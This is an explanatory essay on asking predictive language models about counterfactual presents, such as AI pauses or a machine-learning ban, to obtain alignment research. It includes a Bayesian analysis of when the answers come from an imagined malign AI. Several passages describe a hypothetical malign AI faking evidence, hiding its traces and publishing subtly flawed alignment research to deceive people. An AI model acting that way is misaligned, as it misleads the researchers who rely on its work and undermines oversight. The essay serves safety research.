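# Asking predictive models about a different present: AI pauses, larger research efforts and other counterfactual worlds

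## What it means to ask a predictor about a different present

A predictive model, or predictor, is a system that only estimates which observations will follow the ones it has been shown. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out as predictors. Developers train them on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, to estimate the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. If such a model is given the first paragraph of a news article, it will produce a plausible second one.

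The opening text given to a predictive model does not have to be true. In 2022 and 2023, a small group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, asked how useful this could be. Suppose someone in the future shows a very accurate predictor evidence of a different present, in which governments have halted the development of advanced AI or alignment research employs many more people than it actually does. The predictor would then estimate what people in that present write, including research papers that readers in the actual world could use.

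The proposal grew out of a series of online posts. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) took up Evan Hubinger's question of how to tell whether an AI character in a language model's output is deceptive. Much of the post describes traps for such characters, but a later part leaves the characters out and has the model predict human researchers who work on alignment for a very long time. Jermyn called this the more promising direction in a follow-up that July, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*. Two related posts appeared the same month. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, credited his main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, and Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credited a writer who goes by Janus. Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) followed in September with *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*.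 In January 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton published the long treatment, *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

### Hidden states, a camera and back-inference

Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictor as a network of hidden states, each of which stands for some aspect of the world that the predictor never sees directly. The predictor uses these states to work out which observations are likely. They call the link between the world and the observations the camera. The word comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report in which Paul Christiano and co-authors imagine a predictor that forecasts the footage from a vault with a diamond in it. The predictor forecasts only the footage, so footage of the diamond in its place is the right forecast whether the diamond stays put or a thief takes it and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens.

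For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens, the units of text the model handles. A prompt can't specify anything this process could never pick up, and the model can't give it as an answer. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set that limit aside and imagine very extensive cameras, even one pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, because anyone who can build such a camera can add its output to the training data.

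Given an observation, the predictor has to estimate which hidden states most likely produced it, a step called back-inference, and then predict onward from those states. For example, if we know that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. Evidence about tomorrow changes what we should believe about yesterday, even though causes run forward in time. The same holds for a premise about the present. A predictor given a report that AI development has stopped will also estimate how it came to stop.

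The cause a predictor infers from an observation depends on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine showing a predictor that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the predictor might reasonably guess that he returned home to his family. With much more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead favor an earthquake, since earthquakes are among the few things that even a very advanced predictor would be unlikely to foresee. A better predictor can therefore reach a more drastic explanation from the same observation, which is a reason to doubt that this method will get safer as models improve.

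A predictor also differs from a system that pursues a goal. Jose gives the example of asking a predictor for a lot of paperclips, where the likely result is a person who goes to a shop and buys them. The predictor selects among the worlds that fit the premise by how likely they are. This makes the approach attractive, but it is also a drawback, because the most likely world may not be the one the asker had in mind.

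None of this describes a mechanism known to exist in language models. When a reader of the paper's forum version objected that the framing seemed extremely strong, Hubinger and colleagues replied that they do not expect to find a literal network of this kind, or literal back-inference, inside a model. They use both ideas as ways to think about models. Their paper also lists other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They assume the model is a predictor and work out what follows. The experiments discussed later address whether today's fine-tuned models still count as predictors.

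### Evidence in place of facts

A conditional is the premise that a prediction must fit. A prompt is the most familiar way to supply one, but further training can also do it. Either way, the premise can only describe what the camera shows. For example, we can give the predictor the observation that the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but this doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of premise an observation conditional.

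An operator can't directly enter "AI was halted" into a predictive model, because it is a claim about the world and not an observation. Lucassen and Hubinger describe how an operator could instead ask for a world with global coordination on alignment. The operator starts the prompt with fake press statements, news articles and research publications about how everyone suddenly agreed that the problem was important, and ends it with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". The model then writes the paper. For a halt, the documents would be news reports of the decision, dated web pages about its enforcement, and perhaps a few laboratories' closing announcements. Jermyn's first post was less strict. His prompts had a slot for observations, but some of what he put there was flat statements about what humanity had done. The stricter rule of 2023, which allows only observations,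 is closer to what a language model can receive.

Several things could explain a stack of articles about a halt. The halt may have happened, or the articles may come from a novel or an April Fools' joke. Someone may have written them as a prompt to get a prediction from a model. A malign AI, meaning an AI system with harmful aims that would fake evidence or research to advance them, may also have planted them. Estimating the probability of this last explanation takes a calculation, which is covered in the first case below.

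Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding more observations to make it less likely that the model predicts fiction or a joke. Their example is "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title of a serious book or a joke post. The operator can add evidence that the page was up on several days, that it did not first appear on 1 April, that other sources have analysed it in detail, and that alignment researchers have cryptographically signed it. Training the model on data with dates and web addresses attached would also help. An article observed at nytimes.com is better evidence than one headed "New York Times", although the address is still only an observation, which someone could fake or mislabel.

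Lucassen and Hubinger give the opposite advice. Each specific detail makes the premise less likely, so they recommend the broadest condition that still secures the desired outcome. Both pieces of advice are sound, but no operator can follow both fully. If the only evidence of a halt is one vague headline, the halt could easily be fiction, but adding a treaty text, named signatories and a calendar of inspections narrows the condition to one very particular history.

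### Why predict people

Asking a model for alignment research in its own voice, as chatbot users do every day, would be far simpler, but Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to have a predictor predict itself or another AI system, because the predicted system may not be safe. They compare this to a human researcher doing their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligent AI would write. Nobody should trust that output, even though a human wrote it. A predictor therefore doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous in this way. It only has to be able to represent the possibility of such an AI.

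Their alternative is to have the model predict the most useful text that humans would produce, in a world where AI systems are not the authors. Models do not reliably do this by default. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, wrote a short article on the future of AI for the paper and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." They take this as a sign that, by the end of the text, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author. This is one sample, and they note that OpenAI's further training may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI. When they put the question of authorship at the top of the article, the model gave a human name.

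Their chess example matters more. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, good work of any kind becomes evidence of an AI author, so a model asked for very good work becomes more likely to predict an AI's work. A premise about a different present is meant to prevent this by describing a world in which people are still the most likely authors of excellent research.

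Alignment research is the standard example of what to ask for, though Hubinger and colleagues expect the same problems with any equally hard task. Research suits the method because the predictor returns only text from the other world. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that the people in that world have to write the solution down but don't have to carry it out. A plan that solves alignment on paper but ruins every chance of using the solution would therefore make a perfectly good premise, even though it would be terrible in reality. A world whose advantage is a policy victory or a generation of skilled researchers is less useful than one might hope, because neither fits easily into a document.

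### The present or the future

A counterfactual present is a version of today's world that differs from the actual one. The obvious alternative is to ask about the actual future. For example, an operator could ask the predictor what the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post this kind of work, will publish in 2050. The predictor would have to work out a plausible path from now to then, and the operator would read what researchers had learned along the way. This question needs no strange premise because the intervening years give researchers time to make progress.

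By 2050 the world may contain many powerful AI systems, some of them malign, and they may have written the posts. Jermyn writes in the July post that a future fifty years out has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI. Such a system could pose as a human researcher and publish subtly flawed work, which the operator who asked for that future would then bring into our world. Asking about a nearer future reduces this risk but also yields less research.

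Asking about a counterfactual present leaves out the extra decades, but Hubinger and colleagues have two worries about it. The first is that it may not be useful, because if nobody alive could plausibly do a task, a predictor confined to the present will predict that nobody does it, even if the predictor itself could. The second is that it may not be safe. Research far beyond today's standard is very unlikely to appear today, so a predictor given that premise may explain it in a strange way, for example by inferring that a malign superintelligence has tricked everyone. In a footnote, they add that the predictor might instead settle on a world in which alignment research is simply further along, which would limit how strange its predictions could get. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the particular premise has an ordinary explanation.

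They say they are agnostic about whether asking about the present or the future is safer or more useful. That seems right. Predicting the future gets riskier as the date gets later, and predicting a different present gets riskier as its premise gets less probable, so neither is always safer.

Jermyn had earlier ruled out counterfactual pasts for a different reason. He worried that a predictor might extend its training data forward in time but fail to revise what came before. Given a premise that should prevent the industrial revolution, for example, it might still predict a world with airplanes, because airplanes are so prominent in the data. That prediction would describe neither our world nor the counterfactual one. He therefore allowed only premises about observations later than the training data. His worry still applies to counterfactual presents, because they usually require a different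 past.

Operators who want a prediction about the future may also get a counterfactual present instead. Treutlein observed that a model with only a date in its prompt cannot distinguish a text from 2030 from one written today by someone pretending to live in 2030. A commenter on his post searched for examples and quickly found a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future", so training data already contains texts of this kind.

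For the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues ran some informal checks on the GPT-3.5 models of the time. Even when explicitly told to write from a future date, the models tended to use "today" for the actual present. The researchers also asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and one about midterm elections in years that have none. Because the model missed such cues, its judgments of authenticity are weak evidence of how it handles dates, and the researchers claimed only a weak belief that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They had dropped a future-date example from an earlier draft because these checks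 convinced them that its effect was not clearly real. Their best guess was that models of that period mostly simulated a counterfactual present.

Training could change how a model handles a future date. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on its data in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text, or marking every document with its true date and address. If neither is done, an operator who types a future date may well be unknowingly asking about an altered present.

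The cases are, in order, a complete alignment solution published today; a ban on machine learning since 2000; AI progress stopped by chip shortages, disaster or war; a deliberate pause in frontier AI; a much larger alignment workforce; and a present in which nobody uses the predictor's answer. The last two questions are whether training on data from the other present works better than a prompt, and what current language models do with premises they treat as implausible.

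## A complete alignment solution published today

The most direct approach is for the operator to give the predictor evidence that someone has just published a complete solution to the alignment problem, and have the predictor write out that solution. This is the most ambitious premise and the least likely to be true, which makes it a good case for studying how an improbable premise affects the answer.

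Prompting a model with a title alone will not produce an alignment solution. Hubinger and colleagues gave the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about goals and ethics. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Each result is a single sample, and even the second is only a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment. Many articles claim too much, so another one is plausible without any unusual history, and its contents need not be good.

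To get real alignment work, the operator has to add evidence that the solution holds up, such as signed endorsements from researchers who have checked it. This evidence makes an ordinary bad paper much less likely, but it also leaves very few explanations for what the predictor has observed, and one of them is that a malign AI wrote the paper and fooled the reviewers.

### People or a malign AI

On any given day, it is very unlikely that people have solved alignment and also very unlikely that a malign AI is secretly publishing papers. But the predictor has to take the published solution as given, so it can't rule out both explanations, and its prediction depends on which is more likely. Hubinger and colleagues make this point to readers who find the hidden AI far-fetched, noting that it is also very improbable for researchers to solve the whole problem within a year by the normal route.

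In the chess example, a superb game pointed to human players in 1990 and to a computer in 2022. The quality of the game matters as well as the date. A club-level game in 2022 is weak evidence of who played it, because many people play at that level. Only a game that almost no human could play is strong evidence of a computer. A complete alignment solution is comparable to such a game, since no human has ever produced one.

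There are records of an enormous number of computer chess games, but no human or machine has published a solution to alignment. The problem can still arise even if the training data contains no text by a malign superintelligent AI. The predictor only has to give some probability, however small, to such an AI existing, and a surprisingly good solution will then raise that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to start imitating malign AI systems before any exist.

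In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger suggest why an AI that had already taken over its own world might still publish alignment research. It might suspect that its world is only a prediction, which people elsewhere will read and act on. It might also care about worlds in which it doesn't exist, and expect people there to ask their predictors for alignment research. Lucassen and Hubinger connect this to the Counterfactual Mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent pays money because a reliable predictor would have rewarded its willingness to pay if a coin had landed the other way. Faking some research would take the AI very little effort, and if people in another world copied the result, the AI's influence would spread there.

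These motives are speculative. An AI that has not yet taken over has a simpler motive, because people who trust a flawed solution may build systems that the AI can exploit. Hubinger and colleagues also need to assume only that some malign AIs would want to fool us and that the predictor knows this.

### The calculation

Let *m* be the predictor's baseline probability, before any conditional, that a malign AI already exists and can fake what people observe. Let *q* be the probability of the observation if no malign AI exists. Assume for now that any malign AI would always produce the observation.

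To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *m* is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and imagine 2,000 worlds that all fit the information the predictor had before it was given the premise. In one of them, a malign AI publishes a fake solution. If *q* is 5%, people publish a solution in about 100 of the other 1,999. The premise rules out every world without a published solution, which leaves about 101. The malign AI wrote the solution in one of those, or about 1%.

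If *q* is only 0.05%, people publish a solution in about one of the 1,999 worlds. That leaves two worlds with a published solution, and the malign AI wrote it in one of them, so its share is now about 50%.

In general, the malign worlds have a total probability of *m*, and the other worlds that fit the observation have a total probability of (1 − *m*)*q*. The malign AI's share of the answers is therefore:

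*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. Lucassen and Hubinger do the same calculation for the safe answers. If *n* is the probability that the world contains no malign AI and *x* is the probability of the condition in such a world, they give the safe share as *nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*). The two shares add up to one.

| Probability of the solution without a malign AI (*q*) | Malign AI's share of the answers |
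|---|---|
| 5% | about 1% |
| 0.05% | about 50% |
| 0.0005% | about 99% |

Every row uses the same invented baseline of 0.05%, so the rows differ only in how improbable the operator's condition is. The split is even where *q* roughly equals *m*, which is why Hubinger and colleagues warn operators to expect a malign AI's work when they condition on anything less probable than the baseline.

Any chance that a well-intentioned AI wrote the solution counts towards *q* and lowers the malign share. The calculation leaves out the chance that the predictor treats the premise as fiction or as a test, which matters a lot for current models.

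### What a given share means in practice

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a single answer from a world with a malign AI is enough for disaster, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume the same. This is a worst case, because the predictor would only be guessing at what a malign superintelligence would write, and a weak predictor's guess can't be much cleverer than the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the guess would be inexact but think it could still be quite dangerous. That seems reasonable for alignment research, where a subtle mistake could do a lot of harm and a reader might not find it.

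They also consider accepting the risk but restricting the predictor's answers to proofs that a computer can check. They doubt this would work, because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. The checking system may also have weaknesses, especially if people read the output too.

The share applies to each answer, so the risk also depends on how many answers the operator reads. If the predictor is itself unsure whether a malign AI exists, each answer is an independent draw. With a share of 1%, a hundred answers then have about a 63% chance of including at least one from a malign AI. But the predictor may be certain whether one exists, and the 1% may describe only our own uncertainty. In that case the hundred answers are either all safe or all malign, and reading more of them adds no risk. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a malign AI would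 have a reason to hide its traces from the internet, because this would keep the predictor unsure and make the predictor's answers vary.

Under the formula, an operator can improve the chance of a safe answer by breaking the problem up. Suppose a complete solution has two independent parts, with probabilities of 2% and 2.5%, so the whole has a probability of 0.05%. With the invented baseline used earlier, asking for everything at once gives a 50% chance of a safe answer. If the operator asks for the parts separately, and the two answers are independent draws, the chance that both are safe is about 96%. Lucassen and Hubinger likewise found that separate requests do better than a single one when success is very unlikely. However, the operator would need to know how to divide alignment into independent parts, and nobody has shown that this can be done.

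The operator also has to keep the requests separate. Hubinger and colleagues warn against asking for a year of research, presenting the result to the predictor as something that exists today, and then asking for another year. A year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each round makes the premise more improbable. They note that this has a limit, because the predictor will eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictive model produced the research. That conclusion isn't safe either, since nothing guarantees that the predictor will assume the model was well-behaved.

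### Why the share cannot fall below the baseline

Adding reassuring events to the premise can lower only the part of the malign share that comes from AIs built later. For example, if the documents report that every major AI company will close next month, it becomes less likely that someone builds a malign AI after that. The reports don't make it less likely that a malign AI already exists, because such an AI could fake them too.

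The formula gives the same result. In the best case, the observation was certain to occur anyway, so *q* is 1, the denominator is *m* + (1 − *m*) = 1, and the share is *m*. Any smaller *q* makes the share larger. As long as a malign AI can fake everything the operator asks for, no conditional about later events can push the share below the baseline.

The remaining option is to lower the baseline. Lucassen and Hubinger mention removing training data that leads the model to predict a manipulative AI. They consider this a trade-off because a model trained on less data will be less capable, and its research may no longer be useful.

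The *m* in the formula is the predictor's probability, because the predictor generates its answers from its own estimates. An operator's correct belief that no malign AI exists offers no protection if the predictor is unsure. Hubinger and colleagues think the predictor's baseline probability could be quite high by the time anyone has built a predictor this powerful. Uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could be enough to raise it.

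Lucassen and Hubinger set aside the possibility that a malign AI actually exists, because in that case we would already have lost. They need the probability the predictor gives to a malign AI when there isn't one. A very well-informed predictor might put this close to zero. A predictor that sees only public text would be less able to rule out a system that a company has kept secret, or one that is hiding.

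The same goes for *q*. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war, which an operator might use as a premise because it would slow AI development. If the predictor has an advanced model of international politics and assigns an extremely low probability to a major war, the operator may believe that the premise's probability is comfortably above the baseline when the predictor's estimate is far below it.

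For premises about the future, the operator could first ask the predictor how likely various events are. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be substantially harder for a counterfactual present. One likely reason is that the predictor already has evidence that nobody published a solution to alignment, so asking whether someone did won't reveal the probability it would have assigned to one without that evidence. Asking whether a malign AI exists has a different problem, because the reply will predict what a person would write, which may not match the estimate the predictor actually uses. So in practice an operator couldn't calculate the share for a real model, but the formula is useful for comparing premises and seeing what raises or lowers the risk.

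### When the malign AI has to guess

All of this assumes that a malign AI always produces the required observation. Lucassen and Hubinger explicitly assume that the AI is intelligent enough to anticipate what people will ask for in worlds where it doesn't exist, and that it can arrange events to match with a probability of about one.

If the AI succeeds less often, its share falls. In the middle row of the table, *q* is 0.05% and the share is 50%. If a malign AI fakes the observation only one time in ten, the total probability of the malign worlds that fit the premise falls from 0.05% to 0.005%, and the share drops to about 9%. A less likely premise can easily cancel this improvement. In the bottom row, the same change only reduces the share from about 99% to about 91%.

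Weakening the assumption also removes the strict lower limit. If people are more likely than a malign AI to produce some observation, seeing it is evidence against the malign AI, and the share falls below *m*. This does not help with a complete alignment solution, because people are very unlikely to produce one today.

Jermyn raised this in a comment on the post, saying he was struck by how much depends on the assumption. He suggested that operators could make their premises hard to guess. They might prepare ten strategies that work about equally well and pick one at random, so that the AI could guess the right one at most a tenth of the time. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction.

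Lucassen replied with a small example. Suppose a helpful event has a probability of one in four. Conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a malign AI by four. Now suppose there are four such events and the operator picks one at random to condition on. A malign AI guesses the choice correctly one time in four, so the chosen event is no more likely with a malign AI than without one, and the odds don't change. But the four events have to be mutually exclusive, so together they cover every possibility. One of them was going to happen anyway, and the operator would have got the same help without conditioning on anything.

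He then gave each event a probability of one in eight. If the operator picks one of the four at random as the premise, the odds of a malign AI double. They also double if the operator conditions on the broader premise "one of these four events happens", which has a total probability of one half.

Jermyn agreed that this led back to the post's own advice to keep conditions broad. Lucassen was more cautious about his own argument and wanted to prove something more rigorous before giving up on random choice, because it might still help in more complicated situations. Random choice doesn't look promising for a complete alignment solution. The general request is easy to anticipate, and randomly varying details such as the authors' names would make each version less likely for human authors too.

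### Do unlikely worlds have dangerous pasts?

One commenter on Jermyn's first post, *Conditioning Generative Models*, extended this worry and was nervous about predicting any unlikely world because "the solomonoff prior is malign". The Solomonoff prior is a theoretical rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, and it favors hypotheses that a short computer program can generate. Some researchers worry that certain short programs describe whole universes containing intelligent agents, who could choose their universe's output to influence anyone relying on the prior.

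Jermyn and the commenter discussed a world where people had outlawed simulations. Jermyn imagined that a powerful religion distrustful of computers might be responsible, and that people there would still study alignment. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was now staging strange events so that people in our world would predict it and copy its work.

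The commenter also gave a general argument that doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. We assume our world is safe now. If a future is likely given our present, most of its probability comes from that safe starting point. If it is very unlikely given our present, a larger share comes from other pasts that would lead to it. Some of those pasts are harmless, but the commenter wouldn't have been surprised if they were almost always dangerous. The commenter wanted to predict only worlds that are reasonably probable given today's.

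Jermyn answered that the model's prior comes from its training data, not from a preference for short descriptions. He saw no reason for the prior to favor short programs over what is likely given the vast amount of text the model was trained on. He also asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than people happening to do something strange.

His first answer seems right about the Solomonoff prior, since a predictor trained on human text may have very different starting probabilities from that theoretical rule. It doesn't address the general argument, because the calculation works for any prior that gives a malign AI some probability. The calculation also answers his question. A malign AI that can fake anything is one unlikely fact that explains every part of the premise, while a human explanation becomes less likely with every additional strange thing people have to do.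 However, this doesn't support the idea that nearly all unlikely worlds are dangerous. A premise with a probability of 1% is unlikely by most standards, but with a baseline of 0.05%, the malign share is only about 5%.

The disagreement therefore depends on how *q* compares with *m*, and *q* could be larger than it first appears if the predictor predicts the more advanced field that Hubinger and colleagues mention in their footnote. Alignment research might have started earlier or attracted more talent, in which case a solution today would be much less surprising. All such histories count towards *q*, since people wrote the solution in each of them. If their combined probability is 0.1%, to use another invented number, then *q* is at least 0.1%. With the same baseline as before, the malign share is then at most about a third, however unlikely it is that today's researchers would complete a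 solution today.

How much this helps depends on how far the predictor's counterfactual histories can depart from the actual past. Its training data contains years of papers and forum posts by alignment researchers who had not solved the problem. If the predictor treats all of this as fixed, it will give almost no probability to a history in which the field is decades ahead, and the solution will have to come from a sudden leap. If those years can vary, it can predict a solution reached by more ordinary progress. The operator can make that easier by asking for less than a full solution, or by giving the predictor explicit evidence that the past was different.

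## Machine learning banned since the year 2000

A complete alignment solution is less surprising in a world where people have had far longer to find one. Jermyn tried to describe such a world in *Conditioning Generative Models*, with a prompt he called "Patient Research". In it, humanity bans machine learning in 2000, works on alignment for two thousand years and then produces a textbook, which the predictor has to write out.

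### The Patient Research prompt

The prompt opens with humanity agreeing to ban research that makes machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances. Software that performs optimization gets the kind of oversight that airplane software gets, and computers get chips that block any program an inspector hasn't examined and signed. These rules keep AI systems out of the predicted world, so people probably produced whatever appears there. The hardware rules back up the research ban, because anyone who ignored the ban would still need a powerful computer.

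Humanity also starts to spend 2% of GDP on alignment, and the ban and the spending last 2,000 years. The money and time are meant to make success likely if people can solve the problem at all. Some people break the ban, but no violation produces a system with human-level abilities on a benchmark that the operator supplies. Jermyn doesn't explain why he included violations, but they probably make the history easier to believe, since it would be strange if nobody broke a law in 2,000 years.

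In the year 4000, researchers claim to have solved alignment and publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the next century, other people build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to verify the book. Independent researchers also read it and confirm, to the best of their ability, that it is correct. These checks make it less likely that the textbook is wrong. The prompt then ends with a line introducing the textbook's contents.

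One commenter asked whether statements like these describe facts about the predicted world or only what its writers believe. Jermyn answered that he meant observations, which needn't be text. An operator could specify that physical newspapers report a solution to alignment, or that a camera 10 km above New York would take a picture consistent with people walking in the street. To follow that rule, the operator would need to rewrite much of the Patient Research prompt as statute books, customs records and inspection reports.

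### What the clauses cost

Jermyn accepted that the world he described is improbable. He attributed this to the fact that we don't know how to describe probable worlds in any detail, rather than to alignment being necessarily hard to solve.

Some clauses are more improbable than others. The checks on the textbook add little improbability, because people who had worked on a problem for 2,000 years would surely check the answer. The chip rule adds a great deal. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had about 29,000 transistors, so the rule would have made almost every computer in the world in 2000 a controlled item. The funding clause is also improbable, because hardly anyone worked on alignment in 2000.

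The clause requiring 2,000 years of stability may lower the scenario's probability more than any other. Suppose the ban has a 90% chance of surviving any given century. Its chance of surviving all twenty is then about 12%. If the chance per century is 50%, the total is about one in a million, far below the invented baseline of 0.05% used for the alignment solution published today.

Starting the ban in 2000 has an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a premise set in the past moves the baseline back in time. The relevant question is then whether a malign AI existed in 2000, which a predictor should consider far less likely than one existing now. But a long history also gives people more time to build one. If each century carries a 1% chance that somebody secretly breaks the ban and creates a malign AI that hides itself, the chance over twenty centuries is about 18%. Reports that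 no known violation succeeded don't rule this out, because the reports would be the same if a malign AI were hiding.

A textbook from the year 4000 comes from a distant future. To get a counterfactual present instead, the operator would keep the ban and the funding but ask what alignment researchers in that world are publishing now. The ban would then have to last only about 26 years. However, those researchers would have produced less, and their research might be hard to apply. People who had never seen a large language model could develop theory, but they couldn't run experiments on the kind of system we need to align.

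### A past that contradicts the training data

Either version requires a predictor to condition on machine learning research having stopped in 2000. This premise conflicts with millions of documents in its training data, which is full of machine learning research from later years. A premise about next year can also be surprising, but it doesn't contradict the data in this way.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same conflict with a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020. The model's data runs to 2022 and shows that no such war took place, and they are unsure how the model would respond. It might treat the altered past as real and predict forward from there, which is what the operator wants. It might treat the text as fiction, in which case the textbook only has to be good enough for a novel. Or its predictions might assume that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the past, in which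 case the textbook is what the model predicts that AI would write.

The model's predictions might also follow the premise at first and then drift back to real history. In Jermyn's airplane example, a premise that should prevent the industrial revolution leads to a world that industrializes anyway. In a world without machine learning, the equivalent of the airplanes would be graphics chips, chatbots and papers on training neural networks. If these reappear in the predictions, the ban no longer rules out that AI systems wrote the predicted text. Jermyn also warned that a model in this state would be predicting from an artificially narrow and improbable set of worlds, with unpredictable results.

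The predictor's own existence is also evidence against the ban, since nobody could have built it in a world that enforced one. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model aware of its own situation might treat its existence as a fixed fact and predict only histories that lead to its own creation. It would then predict itself, which is what they most want to avoid. They still consider altered pasts very promising if a model can generalize to them, because an operator could then rule out other AI systems in many different ways and ask for very long stretches of research.

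### Can a model set aside what it knows?

Economists and machine learning researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem. They often want to know how well a language model would have forecast a past event, but the model's training data usually includes the outcome. The forecast then has look-ahead bias, meaning that it benefits from information nobody had at the time. The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

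This often fails even for plain numbers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model to recall specific values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither masking nor an instruction to respect the historical boundary prevented this.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their knowledge ended in a certain year, and counted a success when a model's answer moved away from the present-day one. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time on 675 questions about facts, such as who is president, and about 70% of the time on 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. They succeeded only about 19.2% of the time on 689 questions about the consequences of a later event. For example,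 a model given a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that moved them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

The questions about consequences are the most similar to asking about a machine learning ban. But the Olympics question requires a model to remove one event and correct one date, while a ban in 2000 would have changed which companies exist, what phones can do, how people search for information and the careers of hundreds of thousands of researchers.

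Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in one short sentence, then recall some relevant facts from before it in another. They used the questions from Gao and colleagues but scored them more strictly, requiring the model to pick the answer that was correct under the cutoff. On the questions about consequences, GPT-4o scored 50.5% with the plain instruction, 66.4% with both sentences, and 25.1% when told to think step by step instead. They suspect that longer reasoning leads the model to retrieve later facts about the topic, which make it return to the answer it would give without a cutoff.

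These percentages depend a lot on the set-up. With the same instruction and a comparable measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the questions about consequences in the test by Gao and colleagues and 56.7% in the test by Asai and colleagues, who had kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events since the thirteenth century had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The model succeeded 72% of the time on average with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both added sentences. However, with a cutoff, the correct answer to every one of these questions is "no", so a prompt could raise the score just by making the model more inclined to say no.

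A model can also give an answer that fits the cutoff while still using later knowledge. To test for this in forecasts, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any of the models' training data ended, while the other 276 were decided too late to appear in any model's training data. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

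The models did better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen. Li and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between these questions and the rest, with 91% closed on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

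Two checks suggest that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243). Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions resolved in late 2024, which fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

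Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did better than other models in one study and worse in another. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of the questions about consequences, against 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found a larger gap for reasoning models than for other models, 0.086 against 0.064, even though 98.8% of the reasoning they had to show avoided any reference to later events. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. A reasoning model can work out that a person in 2018 would say 2020, but doing so doesn't remove its knowledge of later events. A forecast rarely has such an obvious uninformed answer, so that knowledge can still shift the probability the model gives.

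All of these researchers told chat models to pretend, and those models are older than today's strongest ones. A predictor shown convincing documents from another history might do better. But the real past is easier to imitate than an invented one, because training data contains plenty of text from 2018 and none from a world that banned machine learning. Recent progress in AI has had enormous coverage, so it probably resembles the elections more than the business figures. The clean written reasoning also suggests that a model might rely on its knowledge of modern machine learning even while writing a textbook that never mentions it.

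An operator could test for relapse directly. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes a check for economic forecasts in which the researcher keeps the cutoff fixed and changes the forecast's supposed date. If the model obeys the cutoff, this shouldn't affect the distribution of its forecasts. The operator could similarly move the machine learning ban from 2000 to 1990 and see whether neural networks still take off in 2012. If they do, the model is following actual history regardless of the premise.

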